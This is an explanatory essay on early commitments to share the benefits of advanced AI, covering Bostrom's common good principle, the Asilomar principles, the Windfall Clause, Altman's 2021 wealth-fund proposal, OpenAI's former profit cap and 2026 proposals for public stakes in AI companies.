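# Early principles committing AI developers to shared benefit: Bostrom, Asilomar and the Windfall Clause

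## What did Bostrom and the Asilomar principles promise, and to whom?

Between 2014 and 2021, several people close to the development of artificial intelligence proposed that the gains from very advanced AI should go to everybody, not only to the companies or countries that build it. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a moral norm he called the common good principle. In January 2017, researchers meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI, three of which concern shared benefit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a contract for AI firms. A year later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published the essay "Moore's Law for Everything", about sharing the wealth through taxes on companies and land.

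Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Bostrom thought superintelligence might follow soon after AGI, since machines as capable as their designers could help design better machines. He did not claim in 2014 that either was close.

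Bostrom's argument that the wealth would collect in few hands starts from how income is divided. For a long time, about 30% of the world's income has gone to owners of capital and about 70% to workers as wages. If machines can fully substitute for human work, wages fall to whatever the machine costs to run, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Labour's share then shrinks to almost nothing, and capital's approaches 100% of a much larger total. Capital income goes roughly to whoever owns the capital, and many people own none. Even in Denmark and Sweden, Bostrom notes, 30% of the population report negative wealth. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) adds that the first developer might gain a lead nobody can close, and that a regime with automated police and surveillance could keep more of a country's output for itself, because it would need fewer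 supporters. The paper presents these as possibilities that advanced AI makes more likely, not as forecasts. Bostrom does not think everyone else must end up poor, since pension funds, charity and taxation could all spread the money.

### The argument for starting with a norm

Bostrom states the common good principle at the end of chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, and the argument leading up to it is about safety. He says a race dynamic exists whenever one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the rival isn't real. The Allies, for example, hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed Germany might be close.

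Bostrom illustrates the danger of a race to build superintelligence with a simple model. Several teams compete, and each decides how many safety precautions to take, though precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and its machine is only as safe as its precautions make it. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, and the Nash equilibrium (the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone) is for every team to take none. Adding teams makes things worse, and, less obviously, so does telling the teams where they stand in the race. Giving each team a stake in the others' success reduces the danger, because a team that does not lose everything by coming second has less reason to take risks. The chapter therefore presents sharing as a way to improve safety. Bostrom returned to cross-ownership in 2025 with a model of open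 investment in AI companies.

Early readers noticed that the model is crude. In *Superintelligence 28*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, the host points out that a team that puts no effort into safety may win nothing of value, so sensible competitors would usually make some effort. In the same discussion, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubts that safety and capability trade off so cleanly, since customers might reward careful firms. Both points are fair, but the rest of Bostrom's argument needs only some pressure to cut corners, which neither objection removes.

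Collaboration would ease that pressure, and Bostrom expects it to spread the gains more widely. Each sponsor of a joint project wants at least a fair share, and the more sponsors there are, the less it costs them to include everyone else. If the project already included 90% of all people, bringing the rest up to the same level would cost those already included no more than 10% of their holdings.

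Bostrom gives a moral and a selfish reason for wanting the gains spread. The moral reason is that whoever builds superintelligence puts everybody at risk, including people who never agreed to it, so fairness requires that everybody also get some of the benefits. Bostrom and his co-authors later gave the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but still bears her share of the danger. The selfish reason is that even a small share would be enormous. The observable universe, if it is as empty as it looks, holds more than one galaxy for each person alive, and most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion. Bostrom admits exceptions. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive gains nothing from a guaranteed share, and a utilitarian may value a billion galaxies exactly a billion times as much as one.

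The selfish reason for promising to share also weakens over time. While nobody knows which project will win, every project can gain from such a promise, much as people gain from insurance. Bostrom calls this uncertainty a veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. As the likely winner becomes clearer, the frontrunner has less and less to gain from sharing, which is a reason to start early. But in 2014 a formal worldwide collaboration looked out of reach because few people took the prospect seriously. A joint project might also have sped up the technology before anyone knew how to control it.

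Bostrom proposed that developers should create superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in the service of ethical ideals that most people share. Responsible people and organisations could adopt this principle voluntarily at first. Later a wider group could endorse it, and governments could write it into law and treaty. By then, someone would have to turn it into "specific verifiable requirements".

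### A ceiling for firms and a ceiling for states

Bostrom sketched one such requirement, a "windfall clause" that a firm could adopt. Its profits would go to shareholders in the ordinary way up to a very high ceiling, say $1 trillion a year, and everything above that would go to all of humanity, evenly or by some other universal moral criterion. That ceiling was roughly 1.7% of the world's yearly output, which Bostrom put at about $60 trillion. A firm that earned $1.5 trillion would pass on $500 billion, or about $66 for each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. If it earned $10 trillion, it would pass on $9 trillion, or nearly $1,200 each.

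Bostrom thought adoption would be "substantially costless" because any given firm is extremely unlikely ever to reach the ceiling, and managers and investors ordinarily ignore such remote chances. This is persuasive about the decision to sign. But once the clause takes effect, the firm owes every further dollar it earns, so its shareholders have an enormous reason to look for a way out. Bostrom acknowledges in a parenthesis that the guarantee is valuable "insofar as the commitments could be trusted", but he does not describe what would make them trustworthy. The ceiling also applies to each firm separately, so ten companies earning $900 billion each would owe nothing.

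Bostrom suggested a parallel rule for states. If one country's GDP ever exceeded some very high fraction of the world's, say 90%, it would distribute the excess evenly to all. This is a much weaker promise. A country producing 95% of world output would give up five percentage points and keep 90, and everyone else would end up with at most a tenth. The rule seems inconsistent with an endnote to the previous chapter, where Bostrom calls it "unseemly" for an ethical project to reserve a great portion of the benefits for its contributors, and compares that to a charity that spends 90% of its income on bonuses and advertising. Perhaps he chose the number because powerful states might accept it. A tenth of an economy many times larger than today's could still make everyone outside the leading country rich.

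### The 23 principles

The Asilomar conference took the norm to a much larger group. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised it and described the drafting in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The organisers gathered opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list, surveyed the attendees in advance and revised the list heavily. At the meeting, small groups debated the wording and sometimes produced several versions of one principle. The organisers then polled all the attendees on every version, and the final 23 principles each had the support of at least 90% of them. The principles may be so general because people with quite different plans had to agree on the wording.

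Under Principle 14 (Shared Benefit) of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under Principle 15 (Shared Prosperity), the economic prosperity that AI creates should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Both principles apply to AI of any kind, including the systems of 2017, whereas Bostrom's norm covered only superintelligence.

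Principle 23, Common Good, reverses the two halves of Bostrom's norm and adds the phrase "rather than one state or organization" to the statement that developers should build superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. A government or a company can easily persuade itself that its own victory is good for humanity, and the added phrase makes that harder to maintain. Bostrom had the same concern, and warned in an endnote that oversight by a single government might let one nation monopolise the gains.

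Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, gave the veil-of-ignorance case for principle 14 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*. He said that some person, company or nation will get the technology first, and that adopting the principle is a way of telling them in advance, "It's not yours." Others interviewed for the article had concerns about the principle's wording. John Havens, who ran an AI ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, thought it left room for people to benefit only as far as they could afford to. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that "as many people as possible" encourages counting how many people benefit, which could excuse serious harm to a few.

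The Asilomar principles cover racing only in part. Principle 18 is a warning against an arms race, but only in "lethal autonomous weapons". Under Principle 5, teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", which is a small-scale version of Bostrom's race dynamic. None of the 23 principles covers competition between companies for markets or between states for economic power.

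The Future of Life Institute's page gives a total of 5,720 signatures. An older sentence further down still gives 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, which is probably why lower totals circulate. The signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They signed as individuals, and their signatures do not bind their employers.

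California's legislature also endorsed the Asilomar principles. On 30 August 2018 it adopted a resolution, without a dissenting vote, supporting them as "guiding values" for AI development and policy. The resolution does not require anyone to share anything. The organisers welcomed it in the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". In 2023 the Assembly passed a nearly identical resolution by 74 votes to 0, but it stalled in the Senate's judiciary committee, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as failed.

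### What would a signatory owe?

If an AI company earned $500 billion in a year and its founders had all signed the Asilomar principles, principle 15 would not settle whether the company must pay or whether its government should tax it. The principle specifies no amount, no recipient and no one to enforce payment. The founders could argue in good faith that cheap and useful products already share the prosperity. Bostrom's windfall clause would at least set an amount, though it would be zero at this level of earnings.

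Within weeks, Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, pointed out that the promise of sharing was ambiguous. Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety, had attended an earlier conference in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar. Sharing, he wrote, "could mean subsistence welfare payments" for people who lose their jobs to AI, alongside "enormous wealth for the owners of large AI systems". He also objected that principle 18 leaves out economic and political arms races. He wanted the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system made public, since otherwise people would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities fairly. The principles did not require this, and he refused to sign them.

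The force of this objection depends on whether one cares about the minimum everyone receives or about inequality. Bostrom and his co-authors care a great deal about the minimum, and they calculate what it would take to give all 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year from 5% of world output. The payments would total about $304 trillion, so the world economy would have to reach roughly $6 quadrillion, some 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, depending on how one measures it. In a world that rich, they argue, the crucial thing is that the powerful give something rather than nothing. An income of $40,000 is well above subsistence, but a few owners could still hold the other 95% of output. Hibbard was more worried about those owners, because he expected inequality of wealth to become inequality of intelligence once money could buy better brains. A generous minimum income does not resolve that worry, and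 Bostrom grants much of its premise, since he expects that rich digital minds could buy vastly longer lives than poorer ones.

The other serious objection, from a commenter in the reading group, is about power. The commenter wrote that everybody would favour the common good principle before superintelligence exists, but "once any party gains an advantage they are not likely to share", least of all with rivals. In the commenter's view, the only hope would be a collaboration so intertwined from the start that no member could break away and keep the benefits for itself.

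Bostrom replies to such complaints that a vague formulation "may serve well as a starting point". That is a fair answer to Hibbard, because people can agree on a direction first and argue over the amounts later, but it is a weaker answer to the commenter. Bostrom himself wrote that "pious words are not sufficient", and his hope that "where the mouth goeth, the mind might gradually follow" concerns people who have not yet won. By his own reasoning, the frontrunner's interest in sharing fades as the race nears its end, so somebody has to turn the norm into binding terms while the winner is still in doubt. The Asilomar signatories did not do that work, and O'Keefe and colleagues took it up in 2020 with a contract.

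## How would the Windfall Clause work, and would it hold?

The Windfall Clause is a contract between an AI firm (the signatory) and a body that receives and passes on the money (the distributor). The firm promises to donate part of its profits if they grow to a large share of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of all countries. Bostrom's 2014 sketch had a fixed ceiling in dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues tie the payments to GWP instead, because a profit that looks extraordinary today might look ordinary in a much larger economy.

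The project began as a legal question. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), a podcast interview, the lead author said that people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had liked Bostrom's idea for a while but had done nothing with it because they were unsure whether company law allowed it. He took up the question as an intern there in 2018. By the time the report came out, he worked at OpenAI, which was also one of the report's funders. He and his co-authors disclose this, but it means a firm that might one day sign the Clause helped pay for its design.

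### What a signatory would pay

The windfall function is the schedule that sets what a signatory owes. The authors offer this one as an illustration and doubt that it is the best possible:

| Profits as a share of GWP | Marginal rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, as with income tax, so the Clause never leaves a firm worse off for earning more. The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. The Clause includes this rate partly for legal reasons, because a firm that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

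In the report's main example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. Bostrom's clause, with its $1 trillion ceiling, would have sent about $4 trillion from the same firm to humanity. Under the 2020 version, the average rate reaches only 18% when a single firm's profits equal a tenth of gross world product.

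Like Bostrom's clause, the Windfall Clause applies to each firm's profits separately. One firm with profits of 9% of GWP would owe about 1.6% of GWP. Ten firms with profits of 0.9% each would together owe 0.08%, a twentieth as much. O'Keefe acknowledged in the interview that the industry as a whole could earn a windfall without any one firm doing so.

World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026, so payments would begin at a profit of $118 billion and the 20% rate at $1.18 trillion. In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing. In its 2025 financial year it earned $132.7 billion before tax and would owe about $145 million, while Microsoft, with $123.6 billion, would owe about $54 million. A firm that earned $500 billion would owe $3.8 billion.

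Anthropic would currently owe nothing because it reported an operating loss for the third quarter of 2026. A leading AI company could spend its income on computing for years and never show a large profit. This is one reason to prefer a trigger based on market value, an idea that O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute he was particularly excited about. Another is that firms can shift profits fairly easily but have little reason to push down their own share price. The drawback is that a firm could owe money in a year when it made no profit.

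### Why directors may sign it

Company directors must act in the interest of the company and its shareholders, and promising away hundreds of billions of dollars appears to conflict with that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where more big American companies are incorporated than in any other state. Courts there apply the business judgment rule, under which they defer to directors who decide in good faith, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. Gifts must be "reasonable", and the courts use the tax code's limit on charitable deductions, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a rough guide. In practice they are lenient. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the court approved a settlement that included company donations to a museum, although one estimate put them at 15% to 17% of net income.

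If triggered, the Clause could require a company to give away far more than 10%. *The Windfall Clause* argues that a court should judge the commitment by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would with stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when the company had recently been worth $100 million, and he later exercised them for more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

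*The Windfall Clause* estimates the cost of signing for a hypothetical firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounting the future at 10% a year, it arrives at $649 million. It multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas standard discounting divides by 1.1, which over 41 years gives about $1.08 billion. The paper compares its estimate with the $414 million in cash that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. The correction raises the cost from 1.6 to 2.6 times Gilead's gift. This only slightly weakens the argument, because Gilead gave that sum in a single year and the $1.08 billion covers the whole commitment.

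The argument is much more sensitive to timing. If the same payments were due to start four years after signing, a 1% chance of owing them would cost about $37 billion and a 10% chance about $370 billion, sums no board could call a modest gift. The legal case therefore works best for firms that sign long before they have any real prospect of a windfall.

Shareholders have about three years after a firm signs to challenge the decision, and continued payments do not restart that period. Delaware courts are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, which here would be the distributor. *The Windfall Clause* also considers China, where company law tells firms to "bear social responsibilities", but it stresses that none of its authors is an expert in Chinese law.

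### Where the money would go

The report sketches three possible distributors. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to fund whatever improves welfare most per dollar. To guard against capture, its managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own countries. An AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, with an oversight body moving money between them. The Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. O'Keefe, who developed this idea with two people at the Future of Life Institute, suggested splitting it into many trusts of perhaps 100,000 people each, since one trust with eight billion beneficiaries would be hard to run.

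Equal payments are easy to understand and hard to divert to anyone's favourite cause. But the Windfall Clause report cites a finding by the charity evaluator GiveWell that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. A fund that follows such evidence gives its managers a great deal of discretion.

Only the Windfall Trust has become an organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a plan for a fund in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share. The fund would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and build up to a worldwide minimum income. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. The Windfall Trust now describes its purpose as "guiding society through the AI economic transition". Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents its main product of this kind, a collection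 of policy options for governments. It also plans further tools to help governments assess risks and design responses. This work is useful, but it is still far from providing the worldwide income in the original plan.

### Would firms sign, and would they pay?

One objection is that no firm with a realistic chance of a windfall would sign. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such a firm could not expect to keep all its profits. If one company earned trillions while many people lost their jobs, governments would be under great pressure to tax or seize its profits, and a firm that had already promised to share might fare better. Signing could also please customers and help to recruit researchers, and these benefits would arrive decades before the costs. These arguments give a firm with distant prospects some reason to sign, but they are less persuasive for a frontrunner. O'Keefe and colleagues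 also say that willingness to sign is evidence that a firm does not expect a windfall soon, so the Clause may attract mostly firms that will never have to pay.

Investors could make this worse by preferring firms that have not signed. A project that earns 20% before tax earns only about 5% if the firm pays a quarter of its profit in tax and half under the Clause. The report proposes letting signatories pay in shares and sell new shares with a better claim on the profits than the distributor has. A former equity analyst replied in an online discussion that neither measure would help, because a company that owes shares can cancel the effect by buying back others for cash, and priority over the distributor matters only in bankruptcy, when the firm owes nothing under the Clause.

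Exempting new shares altogether would help investors, but the analyst pointed out that it would create a loophole. A start-up could sign, sell exempt shares until the original ones made up about 1% of the company, and then buy those back. O'Keefe replied that the best option was probably to issue a special class of shares at signing, worth little at first and ranking below all others, and hold them in trust. This closes the loophole, since the trust would own its shares from the start. But new investors would still pay less for a share in a firm that had promised away part of any windfall, so a signatory would raise money on worse terms than its rivals.

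*The Windfall Clause* has better answers to the cruder forms of evasion. The contract can count the profits of the whole corporate group, including any that a firm books in a subsidiary. The law requires a firm to set aside what it owes before paying dividends, so it could not avoid the obligation by paying shareholders first. If it sold its AI to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would itself count as profit. If the AI is worth $3 trillion and the Clause takes two-thirds of that, shareholders keep $1 trillion, and any sale below $3 trillion leaves them with less. This reasoning assumes that the buyer is unrelated to the seller. Shareholders who also owned the buyer would gain from a low price, and the distributor would have to persuade a court that the sale was a sham.

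Some critics would rather governments taxed the windfall. *The Windfall Clause* agrees that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and might be easier to enforce, but a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, and the companies likely to earn the windfall are based in a few rich countries. The paper proposes letting a well-designed global tax replace the Clause, with an independent body judging whether a particular tax qualifies. Without such a rule, a firm could owe both. The Clause applies to profits before tax, and American companies can deduct donations only up to 10% of their income, so a firm paying the Clause's top rate of 50% and a 60% tax would owe more than a dollar on each extra dollar of profit.

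*The Windfall Clause* almost entirely concedes another objection, that the Clause shares money but not control. Even if the distributor received shares, they would carry no votes. A company could pay everything it owed and still decide alone how to use the most powerful technology in the world.

A firm could also use that power to avoid paying. If it owed hundreds of billions of dollars, it would be among the most powerful bodies in the world, and it might have AI that could outargue any lawyer or hide its profits. The report suggests choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. These measures would help against a firm that still obeyed judges. O'Keefe called the objection "a very serious one" in the interview. He noted that people sometimes win lawsuits against governments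 and giant companies, but accepted that a firm with AGI could "just act as a thug".

### Would it make the race safer?

Bostrom argued that teams with a stake in each other's success have less reason to cut corners. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) tested whether the Clause could provide that stake. They started from a version of Bostrom's race model that he published with two colleagues in 2016. In this version, the chance that everyone avoids disaster equals the winner's level of safety.

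The winner's safety level depends on its lead in capability over the next firm, *L*, and on enmity, *e*, which is how bad a firm thinks a rival's victory would be compared with disaster. A lead of 1 equals the capability a firm would give up to be fully safe. If firms know each other's capabilities, the winner chooses a safety level of *L/e*, up to a maximum of 1. Under the Clause, the winner also pledges to give away a share of the prize, *p*, and *d* is how bad a firm thinks those donations are compared with disaster. The winner's safety level then becomes *L*(1 − *pd*) / [*e*(1 − *p*)], again up to 1.

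Suppose that the lead is 0.1, enmity is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, so that firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents. The formula then gives these results, counting the whole prize as 1:

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.26 |
| 87% | 100% | 0.65 |

Giving away most of the prize more than triples the winner's expected payoff, because the winner is far more likely to survive to collect the rest. Bova and colleagues found that firms gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, and usually gain more when the race is more dangerous. Learning who is ahead rarely gives a firm reason to prefer no Clause, though the leader may want a weaker one. The main exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway, and so only loses by sharing.

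The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the size of the pledge. In the 2020 report's example, the firm gives away just under 10% of its profit, and a pledge of that size barely changes anything in this model. The model assumes that there is a single winner, that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that the winner pays. The last assumption matters most. A firm still in the race may want to keep the Clause because it makes rivals more careful, but after winning safely it would be better off keeping the money.

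Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argued that the Clause could instead intensify the race between AI developers. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company is entitled to 10% of its profits. If the company gives away half its profits and he chooses the causes, he gets 5% to spend on himself and 50% for his philanthropic and political interests. Many executives would prefer that, and their rivals would be more afraid of losing to someone with trillions of dollars for causes they oppose.

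This objection is to the formula's assumption that *d* is the same for winners and losers. If the winner likes donating the money as much as keeping it, and the losers dislike the donations as much as they would dislike the winner keeping the money, the Clause does nothing for safety. If the losers dislike the donations even more, the Clause makes the race worse. Larks proposes that all firms agree on the beneficiaries in advance, and he lists equal cash payments to everyone as one option.

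A commenter objected that all three of the report's sketches give the money to a body outside the firm's control. Larks replied that he was criticising actual attempts to adopt the Clause, and that he knew of no firm that had both signed up to anything similar and set up a legally binding trust to receive the money. No AI company appears to have signed the Windfall Clause since then. OpenAI came closest with its own cap on investors' profits, which it adopted before the report was published.

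## What did Altman propose in 2021, and what have companies committed to since?

Bostrom's norm and the Windfall Clause both depend on companies agreeing to share. In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman proposed that the American government tax the new wealth and pay it out to citizens.

Like Bostrom, Altman (2021) expects income to shift from workers to owners, with the price of many kinds of labour falling toward zero. He is more hopeful about the prices of goods. He imagines housing, education, food and clothing halving in price about every two years for decades, as computing power did under Moore's law. If robots can build a house using solar power and materials from the site, the house costs little more than the rent of the robots, which is low if other robots made them.

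Most of the remaining wealth would then lie in companies and in land, whose supply is fixed. Taxing wages would become less and less effective, so Altman proposed taxing those two assets instead.

### The American Equity Fund

Under Altman's plan, companies above a certain valuation would give an American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. Landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment of cash and shares to use as they liked, but could not sell or borrow against future payments. Altman also suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the tax, so that people could not keep voting themselves more money.

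He estimated that after ten years each of 250 million adults would get about $13,500 a year. His own inputs give almost exactly that:

| | Companies | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion | $80 trillion |
| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | $160 trillion |
| After a 15% fall caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion | $136 trillion |
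| Yearly levy of 2.5% | $2.125 trillion | $1.275 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Payment per adult | $8,500 | $5,100 | $13,600 |

Half of the payment comes from the assumption that values double. At 2021 values, with the same 15% fall, each adult would get $6,800. The calculation also includes every American company, although the levy exempts smaller ones, and it applies the full 2.5% rate after ten years. But elsewhere in the essay Altman proposes phasing the rate in until GDP has grown by 50%, which he says last took 13 years. Adults would therefore get $13,600 after ten years only if AI had already made the economy grow faster.

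The fund avoids some of the Windfall Clause's problems. It would be compulsory, so a company could not raise money more cheaply than its rivals by refusing to take part. It would also collect money long before any company earned a windfall. A company worth $1 trillion with $50 billion in profit would owe nothing under the Windfall Clause, whose payments start when profits exceed 0.1% of world output, but it would give the fund $25 billion in shares every year. Altman wants shares because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. O'Keefe, who reviewed a draft of the essay, liked a trigger based on market value for much the same reason.

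The big drawback of Altman's 2021 proposal is that it would benefit only Americans, whereas the Windfall Clause was meant to benefit everyone. Altman also rejected an upper limit on gains, promising "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one", although OpenAI capped what its investors could earn at the time.

### Gale's objections

William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, discussed the plan with Altman at a seminar run by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In the transcript, GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Gale says he loves the idea of making everybody an owner and agrees that raising income tax would mostly mean taxing labour. But he worries that wealth taxes are hard to run and easy to avoid, and that if the government taxed only companies and land, people would move their money into bank accounts,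 gold, art and yachts.

Altman replied that a company has a share price, which makes it much easier to tax than a person's wealth, and that a yacht does not compound in value. I think his first point is stronger than he made it sound.

The levy falls on the company, so shareholders do not reduce it by selling their shares. A company could reduce it by borrowing money to buy back its own shares. If a company worth $100 billion bought back $40 billion of them this way, its yearly levy would fall from $2.5 billion to about $1.5 billion. Altman raises a version of this problem in the essay, where he worries that companies would return money to shareholders instead of investing it.

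Companies might also move abroad to avoid the tax. To address this, the essay proposes a test based on how much of a company's revenue comes from America. At the seminar Altman said he hoped every country would eventually charge the same rate, then called this "probably a pipe dream". Gale was more optimistic, because America already taxes foreign companies on what they earn there.

Gale also doubted that everything would get cheaper so quickly. A haircut takes as long as it did 300 years ago, and health care and education also need a lot of human contact. He thought Altman could claim victory if productivity doubled every four years in half of the economy. If all prices halved every two years, the $13,600 payment would buy as much after a decade as $435,000 did at the start. If prices halved every four years for half of what people buy and stayed the same for the rest, it would buy about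 as much as $23,000.

When an audience member asked about poorer countries, Altman said that "we will eventually need a global solution". He guessed, with low confidence, that low-wage countries would benefit most from AI. Gale instead expected resources to flow towards America and Europe until a global solution existed. Altman said his own economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

### OpenAI's cap on profits

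OpenAI's promises were to all of humanity. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed in February, OpenAI gave its aim as making AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In its 2018 Charter, under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", the company commits to using any influence it gains over AGI to make sure the technology is "used for the benefit of all". This promise covers how people use AGI and does not require OpenAI to give anyone money.

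OpenAI (2019) capped profits when it set up a company under the nonprofit's control to raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Anything above investors' and employees' caps belonged to the nonprofit. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the cap, which was that unlimited returns might tempt it to release something catastrophically dangerous.

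The cap was looser than it sounds. OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would double about every four years. OpenAI also said in its 2019 announcement that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes".

Since October 2025, all OpenAI investors have held ordinary shares with no cap, according to the company's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI calls the extra shares "significant" but does not give a number.

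A simplified example shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose investors put in $10 billion in total, all with a cap of 100 times, so that they can receive at most $1 trillion. Leaving out the warrant, the nonprofit would get:

| Total paid out by the company | Under the cap | With 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
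| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The shares are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely very successful, and they give it money to spend now. The cap is far better if profits become enormous, the case that worried Bostrom and O'Keefe. If the company in the example will pay out either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, the cap is worth more to the nonprofit on average once the chance of the larger sum exceeds about 4%. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, put the nonprofit's loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Outsiders can't check such a figure properly without knowing the individual caps and the terms of the warrant.

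Altman explained the change in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published in May. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is a weak reason for removing it. If competition keeps every company's profits modest, the cap never takes effect and costs investors nothing. It matters to them only if OpenAI might earn a fortune. Altman argued more persuasively that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, and that ordinary shares are simpler to sell.

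### Public stakes in AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI returned to Altman's idea of public ownership with a policy paper proposing a public wealth fund, which the state would run and which would hold assets for a country's citizens. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and that the fund would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens. The paper did not commit OpenAI to contributing any particular amount. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "a starting point for discussion". OpenAI received more than 400 responses and in August announced grants to 14 outside projects (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

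In June President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public". *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Altman had been suggesting government ownership to officials since early 2025. Companies would donate the shares voluntarily, and industry sources guessed the stake would be 1% to 5%. The government would probably need Congress's permission to hold the shares. Anthropic was reportedly surprised by the announcement and was not discussing a donation. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested 5% from each leading company. No company appears to have donated shares since then.

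Senator Bernie Sanders wants to take ten times as much, by law. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the shares of large AI companies. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centres and advanced robotics, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Besides money, this would give the public some control, which neither the Windfall Clause nor Altman's fund was designed to provide.

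Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. On the same assumptions, a donation of 5% of the shares would pay each person about $100. That donation would equal only two years of the levy Altman proposed in 2021. Both dividend estimates may be optimistic, because many AI companies lose money or pay shareholders little, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay out 5% a year. A fund that owned half of the companies' shares would also bear half of any fall in their value, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses.

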